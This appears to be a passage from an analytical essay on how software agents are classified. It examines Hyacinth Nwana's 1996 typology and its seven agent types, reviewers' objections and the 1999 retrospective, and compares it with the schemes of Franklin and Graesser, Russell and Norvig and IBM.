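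The closed environment is compatible with much of what Mitchell and colleagues want, since people still control what leaves it. The point about complexity is a more serious challenge, because it gives full autonomy a benefit that they say it lacks. They could answer that someone who can't improve an agent's work can still refuse to act on it, but that would protect people only if they could tell when to refuse. In 1980, people had other warning systems to compare, but a user who can't follow an agent's analysis may have nothing to check it against.

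## How Nwana built the 1996 typology

Autonomy is also one of three main attributes in what is probably the best-known scheme for sorting software agents. Hyacinth Nwana published it in 1996 while working at BT Laboratories, British Telecommunications' research centre. Nwana wanted to survey the full range of work that researchers were doing under the name "agent".

### A reluctant definition

Nwana defines an agent only "when we really have to", as a component of software or hardware that is "capable of acting exactingly" to accomplish tasks for its user. He doesn't explain "exactingly", but he presumably means that the agent does precisely what the task requires. Taken literally, the definition includes a working payroll program that somebody runs by hand, since it precisely carries out a task for its user. Unlike Franklin and Graesser's definition, Nwana's requires the agent to act for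 a user, but it sets no conditions on how the program starts, what it senses or whether it decides anything.

Nwana objected to definitions in general because people could recast "any old software" to fit them. He had also watched people on the software agents mailing list propose adding a financial or legal condition to the definition, and others mock them for it. Some researchers had responded to the confusion by coining new words, such as knowbots, taskbots and userbots. Nwana saw some reason for this, because agents differ in where they operate and what they do, but he doubted that the new words solved anything. He therefore kept "agent" as an umbrella term and defined the types under it. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) still find no widely accepted definition.

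### Five ways to divide agents

Nwana begins with mobility. A static agent stays where it is, while a mobile agent can move around a network.

Nwana then separates deliberative agents, which use a symbolic model of their world to plan and negotiate, from reactive agents, which respond to the present state of their environment without such a model. "Reactive" is narrower here than in Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, where any agent that responds promptly to changes is reactive, with or without a model.

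The next basis is a set of three primary attributes chosen at BT:

- Autonomy: the agent can operate without human guidance. It has internal states and goals of its own, and Nwana calls its ability to take the initiative a key element of its autonomy.
- Cooperation: the agent works with other agents, which requires some way of communicating with them. Nwana regards this as the whole reason for having several agents and not just one.
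- Learning: the agent learns as it interacts with its environment, perhaps by performing better over time. Nwana thought of agents as "disembodied bits of 'intelligence'" and held that any intelligent being must be able to learn.

Nwana admitted that his choice of autonomy, cooperation and learning was contentious, but no more so than any other. He includes pro-activeness in autonomy and social ability in cooperation, so these two cover much of the weak notion of agency, and learning is his main addition.

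Nwana also classifies agents by role, but he counts only major roles. He includes information agents, which help people manage the large amount of information on the internet, but leaves out report, presentation and testing agents because they would make the list too long. He doesn't say how to tell a major role from a minor one. Finally, hybrid agents combine two or more approaches, such as reactive rules for urgent events and a planner for longer-term goals.

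Nwana treats every other attribute as secondary, including whether an agent has many goals, tells the truth, runs continuously, or has beliefs and emotions. Graceful degradation is also secondary, meaning that an agent gets gradually worse at the limits of its ability instead of failing all at once. Nwana doesn't defend this ranking, and some of it looks odd for a scheme about programs that act for users. For example, whether a user can trust the agent with a task is secondary, although the user might well care more about that than about whether the agent learns.

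### Three circles and eight combinations

Nwana draws the three primary attributes as overlapping circles and says that nothing outside the overlaps is an agent. If each attribute is simply present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Three of them have exactly two attributes and one has all three, so four count as agents:

| Autonomy | Learning | Cooperation | Nwana's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
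| No | No | No | Not an agent |
| Yes | No | No | Not an agent |
| No | Yes | No | Not an agent |
| No | No | Yes | Not an agent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Collaborative agent |
| Yes | Yes | No | Interface agent |
| No | Yes | Yes | Collaborative learning agent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Smart agent |

A thermostat and a payroll program may run unattended, but neither learns or cooperates, so neither counts as an agent in Nwana's typology. Maes and Kozierok's mail program qualifies as an interface agent because it learns and can act without being asked.

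The table separates the types more sharply than Nwana does. He writes that they differ in emphasis, so a collaborative agent may learn a little and an interface agent may cooperate a little. This is a sensible description, but it makes smart agents hard to identify. Lashkari and colleagues built mail agents that learned from their users and consulted other users' agents. These agents seem to have all three attributes, which would put them in the centre of the figure, but Nwana calls them "static collaborative interface agents" and says that truly smart agents do not yet exist.

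Nwana can hold both positions because he ideally wants agents to do all three things equally well. This means an agent needs a high standard of every attribute to reach the centre but only a modest standard of two to count as an agent at all, a difference that three circles can't show.

### From sixteen cells to seven types

Each of the four kinds of agent in the figure could be static or mobile, and deliberative or reactive, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Nwana names a few of them, such as "mobile reactive interface agents". He concedes that the names are a mouthful but thinks researchers may need them. Adding another distinction, such as whether each agent manages information, would double the number to 32, not counting hybrids.

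Nwana concluded that agents exist in "a truly multi-dimensional space". He decided against a two- or three-dimensional grid because it would be incomplete and inaccurate. Instead, he "collapsed" the space into a single list, a move he called audacious, and described the result as "to some degree arbitrary". He chose the entries based on the agents he knew existed and those he hoped researchers would build.

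The list has seven types. Collaborative agents, interface agents and smart agents come from the three circles. Mobile agents come from the distinction between static and mobile, reactive agents from the distinction between deliberative and reactive, and information agents from the classification by role. The seventh type is hybrid agents.

Nwana's list of agent types has no headings for static or deliberative agents. He doesn't say why, but they were probably too ordinary to need them. He describes collaborative agents as usually static, and most of the early work on them as deliberative. The list therefore seems to name departures from the usual kind of agent. It also has no heading for competitive agents, because Nwana thought agents of any type could compete.

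Collaborative learning agents are the only kind in the figure that Nwana dropped. He knew of no existing agents that collaborated and learned without being autonomous, which is a reasonable ground for leaving them out of a survey. He kept smart agents, which by his own account didn't exist either, because he wanted them to exist. Researchers had little reason, by contrast, to aim for an agent that learns and cooperates but needs constant guidance.

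The closest candidate for the empty cell might be a version of Lashkari and colleagues' mail agent whose user has set the "do-it" threshold too high for the agent to reach. It would learn and consult its peers, but a person would have to approve every action. It could still make suggestions on its own initiative, so whether it belongs in the cell depends on what autonomy requires.

### The reviewers' objection

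Two of the paper's reviewers criticised the typology, and Nwana printed their objection along with his reply. The first thought he had confused what an agent does ("information", "interface" and "collaborative") with the technology underneath ("mobile", "reactive" and "hybrid"), and wanted a two-dimensional classification instead. The second made a similar point but had a different scheme in mind. *What is an agent?*, a web version of this part of the paper, attributes to the first reviewer the view that most agents fit the types but "the types are themselves faulty".

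The objection matters because types that answer different questions can overlap. A program could learn its user's taste in flights and also move between airlines' computers, which would make it both an interface agent and a mobile agent. Nwana could call it a hybrid, since he allows hybrids of any of his types, but readers couldn't tell from that label which types it combines.

Nwana replied that the reviewer had grouped the types wrongly. In his view, collaborative and interface agents are distinguished by their attributes, and only information agents by what they do. He is right about the figure, which uses only attributes. But separating what agents do from their attributes adds a third basis of classification to the two the reviewer had found in the list, which makes the mixture worse. The types also overlap in his own survey, where he writes that many of MIT's interface agents are "in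 a sense, information agents" because they work on the web, and that he wouldn't argue with anyone who classed them that way.

He also denied that mobile, reactive and hybrid agents are merely technologies for building the other types. His best example is the reactive agent. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need symbolic models, because a system connected to the world through sensors can use the world as its own model. Reactive agents are therefore based on a theory of intelligence, unlike an ordinary programming technique, so Nwana's objection to "merely" is fair. But the theory is still about how to build intelligent systems, so it doesn't justify listing reactive agents alongside information agents.

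The reply is much weaker for mobile agents, because Nwana says that the benefits of mobility are largely non-functional. People could do the same tasks without mobile agents, but would need more resources. He borrows the example of a traveller who wants a flight from Baltimore to Austin. A static program might have to request details of more than 200 flights from the airlines' databases and sort through them locally. A mobile agent of less than two kilobytes could move to the databases, search them there and return with a schedule. The traveller gets the same service either way, so the reviewer seems to have been right about mobility. Nwana did accept that an agent doesn't have to be mobile.

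The rest of his reply defends the flat list. He says that he had already warned readers he was collapsing many dimensions, and that an earlier, more hierarchical draft was less clear. He also says that other typologies were just as contentious, including one by Wooldridge and Jennings that he found too simplistic. Faults in other typologies don't fix the faults in his, and the earlier draft doesn't quite answer the reviewer, who had asked for two dimensions, not a hierarchy. Nwana had more or less supplied those dimensions himself, since the phrase "mobile reactive interface agent" already separates the kind of agent from how it was built.

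Nwana's strongest defence is that he "deliberately traded in accuracy for clarity". Most of the paper explains the ideas, examples and problems of each type in turn. Seven headings are easier to follow than sixteen cells, and headings in a survey may overlap without much harm. The list is less useful for classifying a new program, because several types may fit.

Three years later, *A perspective on software agents research* (Nwana and Ndumu, 1999) divided the field more simply into two groups, multi-agent systems and interface and information agents, with mobile agents in the second group. Nwana and Ndumu took the division from two conferences, so it wasn't necessarily a retraction of the 1996 typology. But it merged the types that had overlapped most and no longer gave mobility its own heading. They also argued that a new field is "only defined by its problems, not its methods/techniques",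 which is close to what the reviewer had wanted for at least half of the classification.

### Types that don't guarantee agenthood

The list is also inconsistent with the figure on what counts as an agent. In the figure, a program needs two of the three attributes. The list includes mobile, reactive and information agents, but a program can move around a network, react without a model or manage information without having two of those attributes.

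Nwana accepts that mobility is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. A computer virus, for example, moves between machines but usually neither learns nor cooperates. He says that mobile agents qualify because they are autonomous and they cooperate, for instance by telling other agents where to find some of their internal objects and methods. If so, every mobile agent is a collaborative agent that moves, and mobile agents aren't a separate type. Nwana adds that they cooperate differently from collaborative agents, but his figure has only one circle for cooperation. This standard for cooperation is also low, since objects in ordinary programs make their methods available to each other all the time. Nwana and Ndumu later complained about papers that confused objects with agents.

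Reactive agents are harder to fit in. Nwana contrasts autonomy with "acting simply in response to" the environment, which is nearly how he describes a reactive agent. He also agrees with Pattie Maes's criticism that such systems lack explicit goals, and his account of autonomy includes having goals. He doesn't claim that they learn, and he describes their interactions with each other as basic. One of his examples is a simulated ant colony with each ant as an agent. If each ant just follows the strongest scent nearby and leaves a scent of its own, it takes no initiative and learns nothing, so at best it has only cooperation.

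The ants would qualify if autonomy meant only operating without human guidance and a scent trail counted as cooperation. But the modules of a distributed program would probably qualify too, since they can run unattended and exchange messages, and Nwana wants to exclude them.

Nwana applies the test inconsistently to information agents. He writes that an information agent may be non-cooperative and may not learn. One that neither cooperated nor learned would have autonomy at most. Web spiders explore and index the web autonomously, yet he refuses to call them agents because they generally "neither learn nor collaborate" with other spiders.

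The scheme becomes more consistent if the list applies only to programs that pass the test in the figure. An information agent is then an agent that also manages information, and a mobile agent is an agent that also moves. Spiders fail the test, as Nwana wants, but so do many reactive agents, which he presumably doesn't want. The list would also divide agents into three types (collaborative, interface and smart) instead of seven, and the other four would become descriptions that might apply to any of the three.

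### What Nwana leaves out

Nwana excludes expert systems because most of them, although "largely 'autonomous'", don't cooperate or learn. Calling a program like MYCIN autonomous seems generous, since it waited for a user to supply the facts, but Nwana's criteria would exclude a program with no autonomy even more clearly.

Nwana borrows three reasons from Huhns and Singh for not counting the modules of distributed programs as agents. First, the modules are rarely smart, so they are less robust than agents and don't degrade gracefully. Second, they exchange low-level messages, such as an instruction to run a certain procedure, while agents exchange high-level ones, such as a question about which flights are available. Third, agents typically operate at what the AI researcher Allen Newell called the knowledge level, where a system is described by what it knows and is trying to do, while modules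 operate at the symbol level, where the description covers data structures and the operations on them.

None of these reasons refers directly to the three circles, and graceful degradation is only a secondary attribute in Nwana's scheme. He adds that the modules aren't autonomous in his sense, which would bear on the test, but he gives no argument for this. The point about messages also makes the exclusion easy for a programmer to get around. Later in the paper, Nwana describes systems in which an old program becomes an agent once a separate program translates its messages, as Genesereth had proposed. The old program needn't learn or take initiative.

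Nwana also excludes the "agents" of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who used the word in *The Society of Mind* (1985) for the small, mindless parts that make up minds. He says these are much more basic than his own agents. But they resemble his reactive agents, which are simple, have no symbolic models, and produce intelligent behaviour only by interacting.

### Definitions that Nwana didn't write

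People still use the typology to explain modern agents, though not always accurately. *Foundations of agentic AI on AWS* (Sempf, 2025) is an Amazon Web Services guide that introduces software architects to the subject. Its page *Nwana's typology and the rise of software agents* credits Nwana with defining an agent as software that "functions continuously and autonomously" in an environment often inhabited by other agents and processes. The 1996 paper contains no such definition. The wording closely matches a sentence in Shoham's *Agent-Oriented Programming* about what people in AI most often meant by "agent".

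The two definitions classify programs differently. Shoham's requires an agent to run continuously but doesn't mention a user. Nwana's requires an agent to act for a user, and he treats continuous running as secondary. The simulated ant fits Shoham's definition but hardly acts for a user. A payroll program that somebody runs once a month fits Nwana's definition but doesn't run continuously.

The same page attributes to Nwana a classification by autonomy, social ability, reactivity, proactivity, learning and mobility. The first four make up Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, and Nwana's own primary list has only three attributes. Another page of the AWS guide, *Maturing the field*, gives what it calls a paraphrase of Nwana, in which an agent is a program that acts for a user or another program "in a relationship of agency". This version still requires an agent to act for someone,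 but it explains "agent" by "agency" and omits both hardware and the word "exactingly". The guide therefore has two definitions under Nwana's name, and only this one includes that requirement.

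## Nwana's seven types of agent

Nwana surveyed six of the seven types on his list, leaving out smart agents because none existed yet. Most of the systems he described were demonstrators, and he expected unforeseen problems in turning them into usable products.

### Collaborative agents

Collaborative agents combine autonomy with cooperation, and they often have to negotiate with each other. The aim is for a group of separately built agents to achieve more than its best member could alone. *A Panoramic Overview of the Different Agent Types*, a web version of Nwana's survey, gives this as an inequality, which one can write out as:

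V(agent₁ + agent₂ + … + agentₙ) > max(V(agent₁), V(agent₂), …, V(agentₙ))

V stands for the value a system adds, which could mean its speed, reliability, accuracy or a mixture of these. The condition is fairly weak, because ten agents working together meet it if they do slightly better than the best of them would alone, even if a single program written for the job would do better still.

Nwana's main example is Pleiades, the Carnegie Mellon project that produced the system for scheduling a campus visitor's day. Zeng and Sycara (1995), in *Cooperative Intelligent Software Agents*, describe its two layers. Task agents make plans and coordinate with each other, while information agents each query a particular source, such as the staff directory. In their example, a visitor named Gio Wiederhold wants to meet faculty members interested in databases.

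1. The organiser gives the Visitor Hoster agent Wiederhold's name, organisation, dates and interests. She doesn't have to deal with the other agents directly.
2. The Visitor Hoster asks the Faculty Interests agent who works on databases.
3. The Personnel Finder looks up everyone on that list by querying three information agents at once. Each translates the query into the format of its own source. The Personnel Finder then merges what they return about each person's rank, office, telephone number and e-mail address, and resolves any conflicts.
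4. The Scheduling agent picks the most senior people, eight for a full day of one-hour meetings. It e-mails them to ask if they want to meet Wiederhold, or contacts their calendar programs if they have them.
5. The Scheduling agent builds a timetable from the answers and goes back to the calendar programs to settle any clashes.

No central planner controls the agents, so they have to exchange information about their constraints. The group does more than any one member could, since an agent that looks up telephone numbers can't arrange a visit. But one ordinary program could have queried all the university's databases. The case for separate agents is stronger in the last two steps, because each calendar program works for a different professor and has information about that professor's preferences.

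Nwana reports that the main criticism of collaborative agents came from researchers who favoured reactive ones and expected any agent that plans with a symbolic model to be slow and inflexible. He also found that only a few collaborative systems had reached industrial settings. OASIS, a promising prototype for managing air traffic, passed a test at Sydney airport in 1995 with more than 100 aircraft agents. Nwana still wanted to know how to check that such systems handle unexpected events properly, which would be necessary before trusting one with a power station.

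### Interface agents

An interface agent works mainly with its user, so it may not need a language for talking to other agents. Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk learns from its user's actions and corrections, and from examples the user makes up. Their calendar manager learns in the same ways how its user responds to meeting invitations, and it keeps ratings of how important the user considers particular colleagues and topics. After a wrong suggestion, it asks whether one of these ratings caused the mistake and, if so, adjusts it.

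Interface agents can also learn from each other. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes imagines a mail agent that consults other users' agents when it receives an unfamiliar message. It might learn that people usually read messages addressed to them personally before messages sent to a mailing list.

Maes and Kozierok thought this approach would work only if the user's behaviour was repetitive and differed from other people's. Without repetition, the agent has nothing to learn. If everyone handled invitations the same way, a programmer might do better to write one set of rules.

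Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents with simulated users on several months' worth of invitations and scheduling problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. They had high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones, which matters because an agent acts alone only when its confidence is high. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent, so agents would probably take longer to learn their habits.

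An agent can predict its user's actions well without saving the user much work. Nwana cites Tom Mitchell and colleagues, whose Calendar Apprentice learned several thousand rules over five user-years of experience. Even so, they wrote that it "remains to be demonstrated" that such knowledge can significantly reduce a user's workload. Nwana also mentions Bob Balaban, a systems architect at Lotus Notes, who saw no need for an agent to study his behaviour because "I know exactly what I want".

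### Mobile agents

A mobile agent can stop on one machine and continue on another. The best-known system for building mobile agents was Telescript, a programming language from the company General Magic. France Telecom used it for a prototype that combined train tickets with car hire and proposed the best option by price and time.

Such an agent might have to look up trains on one machine and cars on another. Once it has found a train, it runs a "go" instruction, which names its next destination. Telescript's interpreter, the program that runs the agent, suspends it and sends the next machine its code, its data and a record of the point it has reached. The interpreter on that machine, which belongs to the car-hire company, checks the agent's identity and resumes it from the same point. The agent still has the train's arrival time, so it can look for a car that will be available then.

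Nwana considers security the main objection to mobile agents. The car-hire company is running somebody else's program, which might carry a virus or get into an endless loop and use up all the processor's time. The traveller has sent her preferences, and perhaps her money, to somebody else's computer, whose owner might read the agent's contents or run the agent for his own gain.

Telescript seems to have protected the host better than it protected the agent. Its agents could not write to the host's memory or disk, and *Info on Telescript* describes "permits" that limit the resources an agent may consume. Encryption can protect an agent in transit, but the host generally has to decrypt the agent to run it. A company that uses mobile agents only on its own machines avoids much of this problem. For example, two of Nwana's colleagues at BT built a prototype in which mobile agents moved around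 a telephone network and changed its routing tables to steer calls away from congestion.

Telescript also faced a more basic obstacle on the open internet. Etzioni and Weld (1995) pointed out in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* that every site an agent visited had to run a Telescript interpreter, and few did.

### Information agents

Information agents find, manage and combine information from many sources. Etzioni and Weld's example, the Internet Softbot, ran on its user's system and reached other machines through ordinary commands for searching directories and transferring files. They saw no reason to make it mobile, and thought that moving it might expose the user's goals and preferences.

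They compared the Softbot to a hotel concierge, because the user says what she wants and the program works out where and how to get it. One request was for all the technical reports by a researcher named Kambhampati that the user didn't already have. The Softbot can't plan the whole job at the start because it has no list of the reports, so it alternates between planning and acting. It locates Kambhampati's machine, connects to see which reports are available, and checks which ones are already stored locally before it plans the file transfers. If a service fails, it can try another.

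The word "all" is also difficult to handle, because the Softbot has to decide when to stop searching. It can't assume it has seen everything on the internet, but after searching SABRE, an airline reservation system, it can conclude that it has the price of every flight between two cities. If the user then asks for United Airlines only, it doesn't need to search again. If it learns of a new flight, it withdraws the conclusion and gathers more information. Etzioni and Weld call this local closed-world reasoning.

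The Softbot learns a little. For instance, once it has worked out which Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon a user means, it keeps a record of all the Mitchells there. Nwana classed it as an information agent because learning is not crucial to how it works.

The main problem Nwana reports for information agents that stay on one machine is keeping their indexes up to date as the web changes. The Softbot relied less on an index of pages than many such programs, but it needed a built-in description of each service it used, and these descriptions would also go out of date. It also rarely ran for more than a few days before somebody had to restart it.

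### Reactive and hybrid agents

Reactive agents work without the symbolic models and advance plans that the Softbot depends on. Nwana's best-known example is Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, which researchers at MIT used to build at least ten mobile robots. Each robot's control system consists of layers of simple modules, and each layer has a fixed purpose. The lowest layer might avoid obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and the top might make it explore. A module acts when its input passes a threshold, unless another module suppresses it.

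The layers run at the same time, and higher ones can inhibit lower ones. For example, when the exploring layer has a direction to follow, it can override the wandering layer's choice of direction while the lowest layer continues to avoid obstacles. None of the layers needs a map, so if somebody leaves a chair in a corridor, the robot doesn't have to update a record of where the furniture is. It turns aside because its sensors detect something close.

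This design makes the robot quick to respond, but it leaves more of the thinking to the designer. Nwana cites Pengi, a reactive program for the video game Pengo. Its makers spent much effort analysing strategies for the game and then built those strategies into the program. Nwana found few applications of reactive agents outside games and simulations. He also found no clear method for choosing simple rules that would together produce the desired behaviour, so designers had to rely on trial and error.

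Nwana's examples of hybrid agents nearly all put reactive rules together with planning. InteRRaP, from the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, has three layers:

- The behaviour-based layer contains rules for responding quickly to particular situations and uses a model of the world.
- The local planning layer plans how the agent can reach its own goals.
- The cooperative planning layer makes plans with other agents and resolves conflicts with them.

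InteRRaP's builders tested it with simulated forklift robots in a loading dock. If two forklifts meet in a narrow aisle, the behaviour-based layer can stop each one before they collide, and the local planning layer can look for another route. If neither can get past, the cooperative planning layer can arrange for one of them to back up.

TouringMachines, another hybrid design, also has three layers, but every layer receives information from the sensors and can contribute to the agent's actions. In InteRRaP, only the bottom layer receives this information and acts on it. The layers in TouringMachines might therefore produce conflicting actions, such as turning left and turning right, so the design needs extra control rules that can block the input to a layer.

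Nwana thought the case for hybrid agents was overwhelming, but he reported three common complaints about them. Their designs tended to be ad hoc, many suited only one application, and their designers usually didn't specify a theory behind them. These complaints seem related, because without a theory of when a rule should override a plan, a designer has to decide this again for each new application.

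### Smart agents and heterogeneous systems

Smart agents would combine autonomy, learning and cooperation. Nwana had no example of one, but he predicted that agents approximating them would appear in the long term, meaning after more than seven years. He expected them to have rich negotiation skills and thought some might show what people could arguably call emotions, though he cautioned against using the word.

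He also described heterogeneous systems, which, unlike hybrids, contain at least two agents of different types. His example is PACT, an experiment that linked four existing engineering systems. Its 31 agent programs ran on 15 workstations and microcomputers and communicated through facilitators, the coordinating programs that Genesereth had proposed. Much of the work was getting old software to take part in such a system. Programmers could rewrite a program, add a separate translator, or insert new code, called a wrapper, into the program. A wrapper is more efficient but requires access to the original code.

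Nwana doesn't say which of his types PACT's agents belonged to, so it isn't clear that PACT meets his definition. Pleiades may be a better example. Its Scheduling agent could contact calendar programs including Mitchell's Calendar Apprentice, which Nwana counts as an interface agent. When the two work together on a visitor's timetable, the system includes both collaborative and interface agents.

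### Which hopes had failed by 1999

Three years later, Nwana and Ndumu concluded that the field had made little discernible progress since 1994. They based this on their experience building agents at BT and on papers submitted to conferences. Their conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a systematic count, but they explain in some detail what had gone wrong.

They illustrate the hope for collaborative agents with a traveller who wants to get from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. Her personal travel agent, a program, would negotiate with programs representing airlines, hotels, railways and car-hire firms. It would first have to find those programs, but people still had to build and maintain most of the directories by hand. It would also need to share a vocabulary with them, because a term like "first leg" is clear in a travel booking but may mean something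 else in another context. Languages such as KQML standardised the types of message that agents could send, but not the meaning of the words inside them.

Even if the agents understood each other, somebody would have to write a translator for the airline's old database. After booking the trip, the travel agent would also have to watch for strikes and bad weather, which news services reported in ordinary prose that programs couldn't easily interpret.

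Researchers had made good progress with planning and coordination, but Nwana and Ndumu thought most of the methods dated from before 1994. They accused academics of working on formal theories of belief and rationality while neglecting the tedious problem of shared vocabularies. They could name very few multi-agent systems in use, and noted that those few had started from a real problem.

They also argued that many projects used several agents where one program would have been enough. In their view, wanting more speed or a more modular design didn't justify a multi-agent system. They mentioned a "thermal economy" by Bernardo Huberman, which critics said gave worse results than a single controller. Such a system could still satisfy Nwana's 1996 inequality, because it compares a group only with its own members.

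Nwana and Ndumu distinguished a strong hope for interface agents from a weak one. The strong hope was that an agent could watch someone use a program such as a spreadsheet, work out what she was trying to do and suggest better ways of doing it. They thought this required a good model of how people learn and make mistakes, which nobody had. Researchers had quietly replaced this hope with the weaker one that an agent could use a profile of someone's tastes to recommend films, books or music on the web. Demonstration systems had already shown that this worked.

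Nwana and Ndumu doubted that people always needed the stronger kind of agent, and mentioned that they found Microsoft's animated paper clip annoying. Simple tasks might not justify the effort of modelling a user, while complex tasks might require a deeper model than anyone could build. This argument seems to overlook the task Maes and Kozierok had chosen, sorting mail, which is simple but which people do often and in different ways. An agent may be able to help by copying a user's habits without understanding the user's intentions. In 1999 it was still unclear whether such agents helped enough, and Nwana and Ndumu complained that hardly anyone was testing agents with real users.

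Information agents had also fallen short. Nwana and Ndumu wanted one that could write a report on the financial results of a company's six main competitors, using internet sources and spending no more than £400 on access fees. They found virtually nothing that could handle such requests, and thought the Softbot was arguably still the state of the art. Web pages mixed information with instructions for displaying it to human readers, so an agent had to learn the structure of each page and relearn it whenever the page changed.

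Nwana and Ndumu were harshest about mobile agents, which they called "a solution with no clear problem". Researchers had produced hundreds of experimental systems for building them, but no clear application that depended on them. A mobile agent still had to find services and understand their vocabulary when it arrived, and mobility created new problems. For instance, if an agent carrying electronic cash was paying a supplier and the transaction failed halfway, both the agent and the supplier's machine would have to return to their earlier states. Nwana and Ndumu also expected useful agents to be large, so moving them might use more resources than it saved. They advised developing stationary agents first.

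### Present-day programs in the scheme

Some current programs fit Nwana's types fairly well. A mail service that learns which messages its user treats as junk and moves similar ones out of the inbox is close to Maes's idea of an interface agent. A robot vacuum that turns when it bumps into furniture is a reactive agent. One that also maps the rooms and plans a route is a hybrid, much like the forklifts in the loading dock.

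Mobile code is now common, but it usually isn't an agent by Nwana's standard. When someone opens a web page, the site's server often sends a script to run in the browser. The browser restricts what the script can do to the user's files, roughly as Telescript protected its hosts. Unlike a Telescript agent, however, the script normally starts from the beginning when it arrives, and it might not learn or cooperate with anything.

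A research assistant that uses a language model is harder to classify. It answers a question by searching the web, reading what it finds and writing a report with references, so by role it is an information agent. It can handle tasks like the report on six competitors partly because language models can read ordinary prose and don't need every website to use the same vocabulary. If it also keeps notes on its user's preferences and adapts its reports to them, it has the main features of an interface agent.

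Some of these assistants divide a question among several copies of the model, which search separately and report to another copy that combines the results. If each copy counts as an agent, the copies are collaborative agents. If the copies are only parts of one program, the assistant is a single agent that combines several approaches, so it would fall under "hybrid" in Nwana's list, with the forklifts. Nwana and Ndumu might have preferred to treat it as one program, since the copies all work for the same user and mainly make the search faster.

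## Other ways of sorting agents

A research assistant that uses a language model can fit several of Nwana's types because Nwana defined them by different criteria. Other writers have divided agents into groups and subgroups (a tree), ranked them, usually by sophistication (a ladder), or rated each agent on several scales at once (a space).

Three tests help to compare these schemes. Every agent should have a place, no agent should have more than one, and knowing an agent's place should let a reader infer something else about it.

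### Franklin and Graesser's tree

Franklin and Graesser modelled their taxonomy on the tree of living things. At the top they separated biological, robotic and computational agents. They thought these were natural kinds, because even very young children can tell living things, artefacts and abstract concepts apart. They divided computational agents into software agents and artificial life agents, which exist in simulated worlds. They then divided software agents into task-specific agents (such as their file-system program Sumpy), entertainment agents (such as Julia) and computer viruses.

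Biologists can give each species one place in a tree because it has one line of descent. Agents have no such ancestry, so each gets one place only if the groups exclude each other, and some of Franklin and Graesser's groups overlap. A virus that steals passwords, for example, is also a task-specific agent. The tree has gaps too. A thermostat is an agent by their definition but would have to count as a robot, and an assistant that files expenses and plays word games is neither task-specific nor just entertainment.

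Franklin and Graesser considered dividing software agents further by a series of two-way choices: whether an agent plans, learns, moves between machines, communicates, and has central or distributed control. Five such choices give 2⁵ = 32 groups, but the order of the choices is arbitrary. Mobile agents all share one branch if mobility comes first and are spread over 16 branches if it comes last, although the 32 final groups are the same. Franklin and Graesser recognised that such a tree only lists combinations of features, and then described a matrix with one dimension for each feature.

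### Ladders of ability

In 1991 José Brustoloni sorted agents into regulation, planning and adaptive agents. As Franklin and Graesser describe the scheme, a regulation agent reacts to each input and neither plans nor learns. A planning agent might use ordinary AI problem solving, stored cases, methods from operations research or randomising algorithms. An adaptive agent both plans and learns.

Ranking agents by ability works only if every agent with a higher ability also has the lower ones. Maes and Kozierok's mail agent learns but doesn't plan, so it doesn't fit Brustoloni's ranking unless choosing an action from similar past cases counts as planning.

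Bernard Moulin and Brahim Chaib-draa put social ability at the top instead. Their reactive agents respond to changes and messages, intentional agents also reason about their goals and make plans, and social agents also have explicit models of other agents. A program that plans and learns but works alone would be in Brustoloni's highest category but only in Moulin and Chaib-draa's middle category.

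Wooldridge and Jennings divided agents into three types, which Jennings (1995) illustrates with everyday tasks in *Agent Software*. "Gopher" agents follow rules fixed in advance, such as to remind a lecturer about a class every Monday at 2:00. Service-performing agents carry out a well-defined task on request, such as finding a flight. Predictive or proactive agents volunteer help, for instance by watching internet newsgroups and passing on discussions that might interest the user.

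Nwana, in *What is an agent?*, found this split too simplistic. It also fits poorly with Jennings's own definition, which requires agents to be proactive. A gopher that only follows a timetable doesn't seem proactive, so the lowest class may contain no agents.

### Russell and Norvig's taxi

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) presents the best-argued progression of agent programs, using the design of an automated taxi as its example. Each kind of program fixes a problem with the one before.

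1. A simple reflex agent applies rules to what it senses now. If the car in front is braking, it brakes.
2. An agent that keeps track of the world also remembers things. A single video frame may not show whether an older car's red lights are brake lights or tail lights, so the taxi has to compare it with the previous frame. It also needs to know how the world changes by itself and how its own actions change it.
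3. A goal-based agent considers where its actions will lead. At a junction, the right choice depends on the passenger's destination.
4. A utility-based agent can compare different ways of reaching a goal. It gives each state of the world a number, called its utility, and takes account of how likely each result is.

The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every possible outcome *s*, of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* given *a* and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the back roads always take 30. Both routes reach the destination, so the goal alone isn't enough to choose between them. If utility is minus the journey time in minutes, the motorway scores 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−60) = −24 and the back roads score −30, so the taxi takes the motorway. But suppose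 a 60-minute trip would make the passenger miss a flight, which is as bad for her as another 100 minutes in the taxi. The motorway then scores 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−160) = −34, and the taxi takes the back roads.

Any of the textbook's four kinds of agent can learn, including a simple reflex agent, whose rules may come from experience, though summaries of the textbook often add learning agents as a fifth kind. Treating learning as a separate property avoids the gap in Brustoloni's classification, because the mail clerk can then be a reflex agent that learns.

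It can still be hard to decide where an agent belongs. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold, turns it off when the room is hot, and leaves it as it is when the room is comfortable. Its behaviour therefore depends on both the temperature and whether the heating was already on, so strictly it belongs on the second step rather than the first.

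An agent belongs on the top step only if its program actually contains a utility function and uses it to choose actions. Russell and Norvig show that any rational agent can be described as having a utility function, so if that description were enough, every rational agent would belong on the top step, whatever its design.

### IBM's three axes and other spaces

Don Gilbert and colleagues at IBM proposed a space with three axes in 1995. A technical paper from the following year, IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, describes the steps along each axis:

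- Agency is the degree of autonomy and authority an agent has. At the low end, the agent runs in the background and represents a user. Further up, it interacts with data, applications, services and finally other agents.
- Intelligence runs from storing a user's preferences, through reasoning and planning, to learning.
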